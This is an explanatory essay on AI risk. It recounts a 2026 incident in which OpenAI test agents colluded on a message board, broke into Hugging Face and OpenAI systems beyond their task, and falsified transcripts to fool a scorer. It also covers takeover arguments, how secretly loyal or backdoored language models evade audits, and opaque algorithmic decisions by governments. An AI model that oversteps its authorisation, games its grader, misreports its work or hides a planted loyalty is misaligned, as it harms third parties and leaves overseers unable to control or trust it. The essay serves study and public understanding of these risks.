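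On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that the isolated machines shared. Other agents found it and replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members into OpenAI along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

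The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might produce information for the group.

The agents' goal is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce any flag they needed. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts (the records of their actions) and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

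OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. It would have accepted the flags the agents already had, so the attack could not have improved their score. The agents had guessed wrongly about R′, and their attack did not serve the goal either.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public, and shared them. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, as a base for the attack. They then returned to OpenAI's own network, where by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

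Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR's findings make that hard to accept as a full description. Agents joined the attack although their written reasoning recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another held back until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it then took as authorisation. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. Some did refuse, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. (Bengio and colleagues define abilities such as deception by a system's outputs alone, without assuming any inner experience, and the same caution suits talk of an agent's motives.)

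At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done. All came from small tests. Where the agent's reasoning mentioned a purpose, it was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but human investigators have to rely on the same transcripts, so the false records could mislead them too.

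METR disclosed several limits to its investigation. Its investigators spent six days on the premises and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They could not question the research model, and they may have missed tampering more skilful than what they found. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact any non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

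### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. The company's own chronology supports Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not learn what this meant |
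| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the shared software store | OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
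| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's network | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The worst entry is the one for 27 June, when the alarm worked and staff traced it to the right test but let the test continue. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company refined its monitoring with hindsight, and the alert in June had not led staff to stop the test. Hugging Face, the victim, cut off the intruders on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that they were its own agents.

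OpenAI lost control of these agents under the operator-centred definition, since it could not correct conduct it had not noticed. The strict definition was not met, because the agents still ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could shut them down once it understood what they were doing. In August, after the attack, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the evidence as being about particular abilities, not as showing that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

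Other cases raise the same problem of delay. Another unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The company disclosed this at least ten weeks later, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took weeks to find out and more weeks to tell the government. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such failures to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board. Unlike people hit by a plane, an agent's targets may not know what happened until the company finds out and tells them.

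### A coin flip, or a fault to fix

Paul Christiano thinks the July attack was alarmingly close to the pattern of something far worse. He helped invent the use of human feedback to train chatbots and led safety at the American government's main AI agency until 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, and he and Wiblin have published the text with an introduction.

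Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He sees a high risk of this within three years. He thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes that they will take more care and that the real figure is much lower, but he expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He says that no quantitative model or record of similar events supports any such number, so his estimate is one expert's judgement.

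The argument behind the number starts from the gap between R′ and R. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In the software example, an agent that controlled the grader could award itself 1.0 every time, and would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking the grader back. Wiblin's introduction describes the July attack as unfolding almost like a takeover attempt. The main elements missing were treating humans as obstacles and aiming for a full takeover.

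To escape control, a system would also need to be strong enough to overcome its operators. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (BetaKit, 2026) reports that Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research and that, in his second lecture, he pointed to mathematics, where he thought October's advances alone had surpassed those of the previous decade. He does not think slowing down would be easy. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he worried that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety, somebody might well steal it.

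People can take these failures seriously and still see them as engineering problems. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", but its technical report also calls it an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Transformer that the solution lies in careful measurement and monitoring, transparency and "an engineering mentality". After the GitHub incident, OpenAI withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and put it back to work internally.

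This view fits the events of July fairly well. The company could have removed the broken tasks or kept its monitors running. It is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. A grader that rewards honest reports of failure reduces the incentive to cheat. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by up to a hundredfold.

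Even so, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 7 attackers out of 700, if it carried over directly, and a single agent started the message board. A company's count of the hacks it has patched also leaves out any it never saw. However, Christiano told reporters before the lectures that such incidents had so far caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. His forecast depends on much stronger systems taking the steps that the July agents did not. Nobody has observed that, and the agents that refused to join are some evidence that training can instil limits that hold under pressure from other agents.

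One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Whether that is right depends largely on what models learn when developers train them against the cheating they have caught. The models may learn to do what the operator wants, in which case engineers can keep fixing faults as they appear. But they may instead learn which kinds of cheating get caught, and the number of detected cases will fall either way.

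## Models that secretly serve one party

The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't working for anyone, but someone with influence over a model's training could deliberately make it misbehave for their own benefit.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarises a 2026 paper, counts a model as secretly loyal only if somebody intentionally made it so and nobody has disclosed this to the people who run, audit or use it. The principal, the party whose interests the model serves, could be a government, a company or a single executive.

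### Loyalties, backdoors, biases and accidents

Suppose the bank buys a chatbot to advise its customers on mortgages. It could go wrong, or appear to, in several ways.

| What the chatbot does | What to call it |
|---|---|
| Approves any application that contains a certain odd phrase | Fixed-trigger backdoor |
| Recommends the bank's own mortgages, as the bank's published terms say it will | Openly stated bias |
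| Recommends loans that customers cannot afford, because training rewarded sales | Accidental misaligned goal |
| Steers customers towards one builder's flats when this will not look odd, because an engineer at the chatbot's maker arranged it | Secret loyalty |

A backdoor ties a fixed input to a fixed response, so anyone who learns the input can use it. The builder's chatbot needs no such trigger, but it has to work out for itself when and how to help him. Real cases could fall in between. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* rates them on how many situations activate the loyalty and on how freely the model chooses its actions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, reserve the term "secret loyalty" for systems that pursue their true controllers' interests "reliably and flexibly". Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that the main difference between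 a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty is how capable the model is. Tampering that gives today's model a crude bias might give a later one the ability to scheme.

If a bias is public, customers can discount it and rivals can advertise against it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper behind the research agenda, therefore argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with open loyalties but not with secret ones. Some undeclared biases are also fairly easy to find. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about a general political slant, such as one towards the Chinese Communist Party, because it shows up when testers keep asking about politics. (They admit that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.)

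An accidental goal may hurt customers as much as a secret loyalty does. But nobody is trying to hide an accidental goal, and an investigator can't find it by asking who benefits.

One reader of *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that language models lack a person's continuity, which makes "loyalty" hard to apply to them. The objection has some force if the word implies feelings. But Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, use a definition that needs neither feelings nor memory. They compare a tampered model with the original when some private condition holds, for example when a user has a certain kind of political view:

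probability that the tampered model favours A > probability that the original favours A

When the condition doesn't hold, the two models should behave alike. The loyalty is in the weights, so it remains even if the chatbot keeps no memory of its conversations.

### Who could introduce one

Banerjee and Aarne point out that tampering with a network's training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. The bank sees only the chatbot's recommendations, each of which may look sensible.

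Counting the recommendations would help only a little. If the builder deserves 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, chance alone would give him 120 or more about one time in fifty. A bank that checked builders, estate agents, insurers and solicitors for gaps of this size would find many that arose by chance, and would have no reason to single out this builder unless it already suspected him.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with leading AI systems. States have money, skilled hackers and sometimes recruits inside the companies, though they risk retaliation if someone traces the attack to them. Outside attackers with fewer resources can put material on the public internet, but they can't be sure that a company will train on it or that it will have the effect they want. Banerjee and Aarne rate company insiders as moderately likely to try. Engineers can reach the training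 process directly, and executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

Davidson and colleagues see the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk. This conflicts less than it seems to with Banerjee and Aarne's assessment, which counts every kind of tampering, including crude sabotage, while Davidson and colleagues are concerned with flexible loyalties. In April 2025 they thought that instilling such a loyalty took so much technical work that it would be very difficult to do unnoticed in a prominent system. A chief executive, however, is unusually well placed to remove the people who would notice.

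In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone else's behalf. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face a month later weakens that judgement somewhat, but the agents left investigators so many messages that they would not have hidden a principal for long.

### How a loyalty could pass to later models

Today a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need engineers to build it, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that has replaced those engineers with AI systems that obey its chief executive. He could order these systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and no other human would have to know. That model would help design its successor, which would help design the next. Eventually the company might supply a descendant to a government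 or an army, where it could help him seize power.

They expect the first step to be the hardest, because other AI models in the company might detect the attempt and oppose it. Once loyal systems do most of the development, they would help with later attempts. The loyalty could also spread within a single generation, because a company may run its whole AI workforce as copies of one model. Even separately designed models could be compromised if the same loyal systems designed them all.

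This account depends on companies handing AI research over to AI systems and on people no longer checking the results closely. Companies have started the handover. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that models increasingly automate the development of their successors. Whether checks will keep up is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues themselves give reasons for hope. Testers can try a model on any input they like, researchers can study its internal activity, and a loyalty may require training so unusual that it can be detected in the data. But auditors may have weaker AI tools than the company they audit, or too little access to use the tools they have.

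Auditors would also have more than one chance to find a loyalty that each model passes on to the next. If each generation's audit had an independent 30% chance of finding it, the loyalty would get through five audits only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But the audits might not be independent. Five audits may be little better than one if the same tests miss the loyalty for the same reason every time, or if a loyal model helps to run them.

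### An auditing game with a hidden objective

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a planted objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and colleagues. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model using methods including behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of its training data.

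*AuditBench* (2026), a later study of auditing methods, notes that three of the four teams found the objective. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed. Only one team lacked access, so the game cannot show how much of that team's failure was due to the missing data.

Sources differ on how well direct questions worked. Lamerton and Roger report a 0% success rate under realistic conditions, while *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the results mixed. Lamerton and Roger also report that feature dictionaries can recover hidden objectives of this kind.

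The result is encouraging for auditors with generous access, but auditors with less access have done worse. *AuditBench* cites another experiment from 2025 in which black-box access (access only to a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The game run by Marks and colleagues also did not test whether auditors could find a secret loyalty, because the planted objective favoured no particular person.

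### An audit for loyalty to a politician

Lamerton and Roger tested that directly. They trained the 1.5-billion, 7-billion and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen 2.5, a language model whose weights are freely available. Each was supposed to encourage violence, sabotage or other extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already showed extreme views in his favour. With everyone else it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

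The loyalty appeared in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the intended politician that did not meet the condition, and at most 1% of those about somebody else. In ordinary conversations, the models' word predictions hardly differed from those of the original models, so somebody using one to draft letters would have had no reason to suspect the loyalty.

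The researchers then audited the models with five fixed black-box techniques. They asked each model whom it served. They wrote the start of its answer, or of its supposedly private notes, and let it continue. They also prompted it without the usual chat format and had it write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, model and level of knowledge, they collected 30 answers to ten hand-written prompts. They checked every apparent success by hand.

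| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate on any of the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and when this loyalty activates | 0% |
| The same as in the second row, and which politician it favours | 17% |

All 45 combinations of technique, model and knowledge in the first three rows came out at zero. That is stronger evidence than a single zero, because a technique that worked one time in twenty would still find nothing in 30 independent tries about a fifth of the time.

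The 17% is five answers out of 30, from direct questions to the middle-sized model. An auditor needs only one true admission, but has to be able to recognise it. Lamerton and Roger could do so because they had planted the loyalty themselves. A real auditor would not know what loyalty to look for, and models under this kind of questioning also invent hidden objectives. Across the whole exercise, the AI judge that first sorted the answers flagged 106 as admissions, and a check by hand confirmed only 71.

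The researchers also used Petri, an AI agent that audits a model through longer conversations. It could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals until it had both the politician's name and the condition. Even then, the behaviour appeared in 40–50% of its conversations with the loyal models, while the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

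Comparing politicians gave clearer results. When the condition was known, the fixed techniques found signs of loyalty to the right politician in 18% of the middle-sized model's answers, compared with 4–8% for each of four others. This supports the claim in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that having a specific principal to look for helps defenders. They can list the suspects and check whether the model treats one of them specially. But with 100 possible principals and 50 possible conditions, an auditor who held 20 conversations for each combination would need 100,000 in total. Lamerton and Roger consider searching every combination impractical even for a moderately broad list.

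### Checking the data and reading the weights

Checks of the training data did better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones in several proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were harmful. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three was, which is still enough to start an investigation.

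The check still missed many harmful conversations. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12, so fewer than half of them got the top rating. The monitor's task was also fairly easy, because a conversation that encourages political violence is plainly alarming. Training examples that favoured a builder's flats might look like ordinary sales advice. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may escape such checks, and Banerjee and Aarne cite one that an AI filter missed even when researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

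Another of their results favours defenders. Instilling the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, while a simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000 examples. If broader loyalties need even more data, Davidson and colleagues may be right that some will be detectable in the training data, at least by people who are allowed to see it.

The study's largest model is small by current standards, and the loyalty covered one narrow situation. The loyalty showed up less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the main tests, which makes it harder to find but less useful to a principal. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make it more reliable, but they have not shown that anyone can build the flexible loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear.

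They also did not test any method that reads a model's weights or internal activity, and such methods might do much better. Other researchers have caught some backdoored models with simple probes, and Gurnee and colleagues found signs of hidden aims in their models' internal activity. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests looking for evidence that a model gives one person or organisation special weight when it decides what to do. Such evidence may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge, since a mortgage chatbot will have plenty of internal activity about a large builder whether or not it favours him. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions in their field, that some kinds of hidden behaviour cannot be detected by any efficient test.

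Even an undetected loyalty may not be very useful to the party it serves. According to the research agenda, good monitoring of a model's work could limit the model to subtle, low-stakes actions on that party's behalf, unless the attacker has also compromised the monitor.

### Whether any deployed model has carried one

Neither *A research agenda for secret loyalties* nor Banerjee and Aarne's report names a deployed model known to have had a deliberate secret loyalty. This is weak evidence that none has had one, because the black-box audits found so little. Banerjee and Aarne doubted whether models were capable enough for a sophisticated loyalty, which is a better reason to think that none was at work by mid-2026. Their doubts don't apply to narrow loyalties, which Lamerton and Roger built into a fairly small model.

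At least one deployed model has carried a backdoor. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safeguards. He did this alone and from outside the company, but the backdoor did not make the model serve him or anyone else in particular.

The closest thing to a loyalty in public use involved Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it turned out that Grok consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but called it unintended, and said it had emerged from what the model knew about its own origins. If so, Grok favoured Musk's opinions by accident, and the research agenda's definition would exclude the case because it requires intention, though the abstract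 of the underlying paper leaves intention out. Outsiders could see whose views Grok was looking up, but they would probably need xAI's own records to find out whether anyone had intended it.

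## Decisions by public authorities that nobody can explain

Outsiders seldom see the internal records that would show why an AI system favoured one person or turned down another. A group of American scholars and writers who were suing the federal government obtained some in January 2026, after a judge ordered the government to release them. With these records, readers can trace a decision from the data to the person affected and see where the reasons for it were lost.

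### How a whaling museum lost its grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds research and exhibitions in subjects such as history and literature. Applications normally go to panels of specialists, then to staff, an advisory council, and finally the agency's chair. In March 2025 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience in government or in judging humanities work. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the case, describes what they did.

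The president had told agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated their grants for any connection to it. Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he turned to those the staff had marked as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and fit in 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

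A whaling museum described its plan for an "inclusive" exhibition around a full-size whale skeleton. ChatGPT answered yes, on the ground that an inclusive experience was in line with DEI principles. It gave the same answer for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a plan to save old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and all four projects lost their grants.

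| Who had to judge | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and Cavanaugh | A short description and ChatGPT's one-line answer | The application, the specialists' reviews and a definition of DEI |
| Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair | A spreadsheet with a "DEI Rationale" for each grant | The knowledge that ChatGPT had written rationales in it |
| The grantees | A form letter about the agency's priorities and the president's agenda | The rationale, and the names of the people who had made the decision |
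| The court, at first | 27 documents | Any mention of keyword searches or ChatGPT |

McDonald objected on 1 April, writing to Fox that a grant should continue if its rationale showed no DEI component, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice, and DOGE sent the letters with McDonald's typed signature.

The loss of reasons at the start of this chain is easy to miss because ChatGPT gave a reason in plain English every time. But that an edition of Roman laws "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" is no reason to call it DEI. The sentence also may not have described what produced the answer. Researchers found, for example, that one model gave a false account of how it did addition. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the two men wanted a yes and supplied one. That is a guess, and the words "relate at all" would explain many of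 the answers without it. Nobody involved in the case could determine which explanation was right.

Opacity explains less about these cancellations than the chatbot's role suggests. Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "melting pot" and "gay" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". This keyword search served the same purpose as the chatbot, and anyone can understand how it works. DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the previous administration, so many of the others would probably have been cancelled regardless of ChatGPT's output. ChatGPT gave people who had not read the applications a justification for each of roughly a thousand cancellations, with almost no effort on their part. McMahon found no example of a grant that Fox saved because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

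### What the courts decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon declared more than 1,400 grant cancellations unlawful. She held that the government had punished grantees for their perceived views and discriminated by characteristics such as race and sex, and that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants.

The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and compared the excuse to that of a lawyer who blames a chatbot for the invented cases in a brief. This part of the ruling probably matters most for other public bodies, because it means that officials are responsible for the outputs they adopt, even if they cannot explain them. Lucien Kalfon had feared that officials would hide behind the machine, and in this case the government tried to do so without success.

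None of the three grounds was opacity. The cancellations would have been just as unlawful if Fox had understood ChatGPT perfectly, and McMahon says it did not matter whether a grant really had anything to do with DEI. Secrecy did delay the case, though, because she could not review the decisions without knowing how DOGE had made them. She ordered the government to complete its record. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026, nine months after the cancellations. A museum that had not sued would have had no way to get them.

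The ruling is not final, because the government appealed on 6 July. McMahon had ordered it to withdraw the cancellations but not to pay the money at once. Later in the year the Supreme Court refused to hear a separate case about cancelled grants to researchers at the University of California, as CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reported. The refusal left in place an appeal court's view that those cancellations had probably violated the right to free speech. It also left the wider legal questions open, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. The case has little bearing on AI, because the researchers' lawyers said that the agencies had used keyword searches.

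A Dutch court has ruled more directly on opacity. SyRI was a government system that combined personal records from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind it for violating the right to private life. The state had refused to disclose the system's risk model or indicators, and the court held that this made the system impossible to check.

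### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

By then, a model used by the Dutch tax authority had contributed to a much larger disaster. The authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. In 2013 it began using the model to give each application a risk score and send the highest-scoring ones to an official. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a "black box" that learned from past applications. Its risk factors included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

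The official who received the file was supposed to be the safeguard, but Amnesty found that officials got no information about why the model had given an application a high score. An official therefore had reason to suspect a family but did not know of what. If nationality had pushed the score over the threshold, the official could not notice that, and the family could not complain about it.

A system that learns from earlier checks can also make an old suspicion look like a fact. Suppose 5% of the claims in each of two groups contain an error. Officials check 500 of the 1,000 claims from one group and 100 of the 1,000 from the other, so they find 25 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. A model that treated every unchecked claim as correct would rate the first group as five times as risky.

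Most of the harm came after the check. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing. A mother who received €12,000 in a year but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to return all of it. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents fraudsters over small mistakes and refused them a normal repayment plan. Some parents who asked to see their files received page after page of blacked-out text.

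This affected tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or of immigrant background. Debts ran to tens of thousands of euros, and parents lost jobs, homes and marriages. Some children went into care, although it is hard to establish how often the debts were the cause.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The report also blamed ministers, the courts and parliament, which had passed the law. The government resigned a month later.

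This was only partly an algorithm scandal. In the best-known investigation, officials stopped the benefits of some 300 parents because they used the same childcare agency, and the risk model played no part in choosing them. The all-or-nothing rule was public and easy to understand. A fully transparent model would still have exposed families to that rule. But with such a model, an honest official could have seen that the authority was selecting people by nationality, years before the regulator found out.

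### A model that experts can inspect

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, chose a simpler kind of model for an equally serious decision. Since 2016, the staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The score reflects the estimated chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The staff then decide whether to investigate.

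Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government systems into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system. The Allegheny tool, at least in its early versions, is best described as a glass box, because its weights came from data but an expert could read them. It used a form of regression, which multiplies each fact about a family by a weight and adds up the results. An invented example with two facts shows what an inspector can learn from such a model:

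score = −4 + 0.5 × earlier reports + 0.9 × (1 if the family receives benefits, otherwise 0)

A standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. For a family with two earlier reports and no benefits, the score is −3 and the probability about 5%. If the same family receives benefits, the score is −2.1 and the probability about 11%. The inspector can see that receiving benefits more than doubles the estimate, and can ask the county to justify counting benefits or stop counting them. With a large neural network, she could find the effect for this family by running the network twice, once with benefits and once without, but the effect might be different for the next family.

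The county published an account of its method, and outside researchers have studied the tool closely. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool alone would have sent Black children's cases for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points. The staff could disagree with the score and often did, whereas the Dutch officials and DOGE's two young men lacked the information or the wish to do so.

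Weights can be readable and still unfair. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objects in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the county's data come largely from public services, so they record a poor family that asks the county for help but not a family that pays for a private therapist. Even handwritten rules can discriminate. Rystrøm's group gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The rule does not mention women, but it could exclude many who have taken maternity leave. Experts have access to the model, but the county has not let parents see their own scores. In the terms used earlier, the tool avoids deep opacity but can still be shallowly opaque to the families.

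### Why public power needs reasons

One reason to hold public bodies to a stricter standard than banks is that a parent cannot choose another tax authority the way a borrower can try another bank. The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government through algorithms that organise data and limit what people can do. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he shares Kissinger's worry about good decisions that nobody can explain, and adds that citizens may lose their part in making them.

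Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy*, turn the worry into an argument. In outline:

1. Public officials may exercise power over people only for reasons that fit the aims of the democratic lawmaker.
2. Those reasons must be accessible to the people subject to the decision. Philosophers call this publicity.
3. The output of an opaque system supplies no such reasons.
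4. So a decision that rests on the output alone lacks democratic legitimacy.

The NEH case illustrates the first premise. Congress had told the agency to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including that of minorities. DOGE treated that same quality as a reason for cancellation. Once the reason became public, anyone could compare it with the statute and see the conflict.

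Kate Vredenburgh's article *The Right to Explanation* (2022) supports the second. She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which requires knowing how an institution makes its decisions so that they can plan beforehand and object afterwards. If anyone had told the whaling museum that its skeleton was being linked to DEI, it could have explained in two sentences that there was no connection.

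People can most reasonably reject the third premise. An authority might have a good reason for using a risk score, for example that it finds more fraud with fewer intrusive checks, even though a score of 0.87 is not itself a reason. Many people accept a draft by lottery as legitimate, although nobody can explain why it picked one man for military service and not his neighbour. But the comparison fails because a lottery treats everyone alike and everyone can see that it does, whereas a risk model treats people differently because of facts about them, some of which the law may forbid it to use. To know that the model deserves the trust they give a lottery, people would need information that they cannot get because the model is opaque.

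An authority can also put a person between the score and the decision and ask her to give the reasons. Beckman and his co-authors accept that this can make a difference. They do not condemn every use of machine learning. They ask how far it replaces decisions that used to rest on accessible reasons, and whether the surrounding institutions still require someone to give reasons. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is more accommodating. Where nobody can explain an individual output, he would have authorities publish stable principles about what the system is for, give short written reasons when the stakes are high, and offer a review with a real chance of changing the result.

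Those substitutes are worth having, but the Dutch case shows how they can fail. An official there took a second look, but knew only that the score was high. A letter of reasons written after the decision may also be no truer than ChatGPT's rationales. A second look helps if the reviewer can gather her own evidence about the family and base her decision on it. The score then only determines whose file she opens, which still burdens the family, but less than losing the benefit would.

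Abiri's proposals also have a slightly different aim, because he uses "legitimacy" to mean that people widely believe the power over them is rightful, while Beckman's group uses it to mean that the power actually is rightful. A government could win acceptance for an unjust system by sending friendly letters, and people might distrust a fair one, so evidence that the public is satisfied would not answer the democratic argument.

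Suppose that officials who can explain their decisions wrongly refuse 10 claims in 100, and an opaque system wrongly refuses 5. The argument for giving people reasons still counts against the system, even though using officials would mean five more wrongful refusals in every 100 claims. Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody would know the system's error rate unless wrongly refused people could find out and appeal. That reply is fair where errors only come to light through complaints, but weaker where the authority can check a random sample thoroughly. The argument is most convincing for decisions that take something from a particular person, and much less so for decisions about which bridges to inspect first.

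### Whether human officials are any clearer

Officials do not always know why they decided as they did, and sometimes they know and do not say. Müller reports that Zerilli, Knott and two colleagues, who raised this objection in a 2019 article, suspect a double standard, in which people demand a level of explanation from machines that human beings do not always reach. A judge explains her decision by saying what she believed and what she was trying to do, not by describing what happened in her brain, and they think it would be fair to ask for much the same from a machine.

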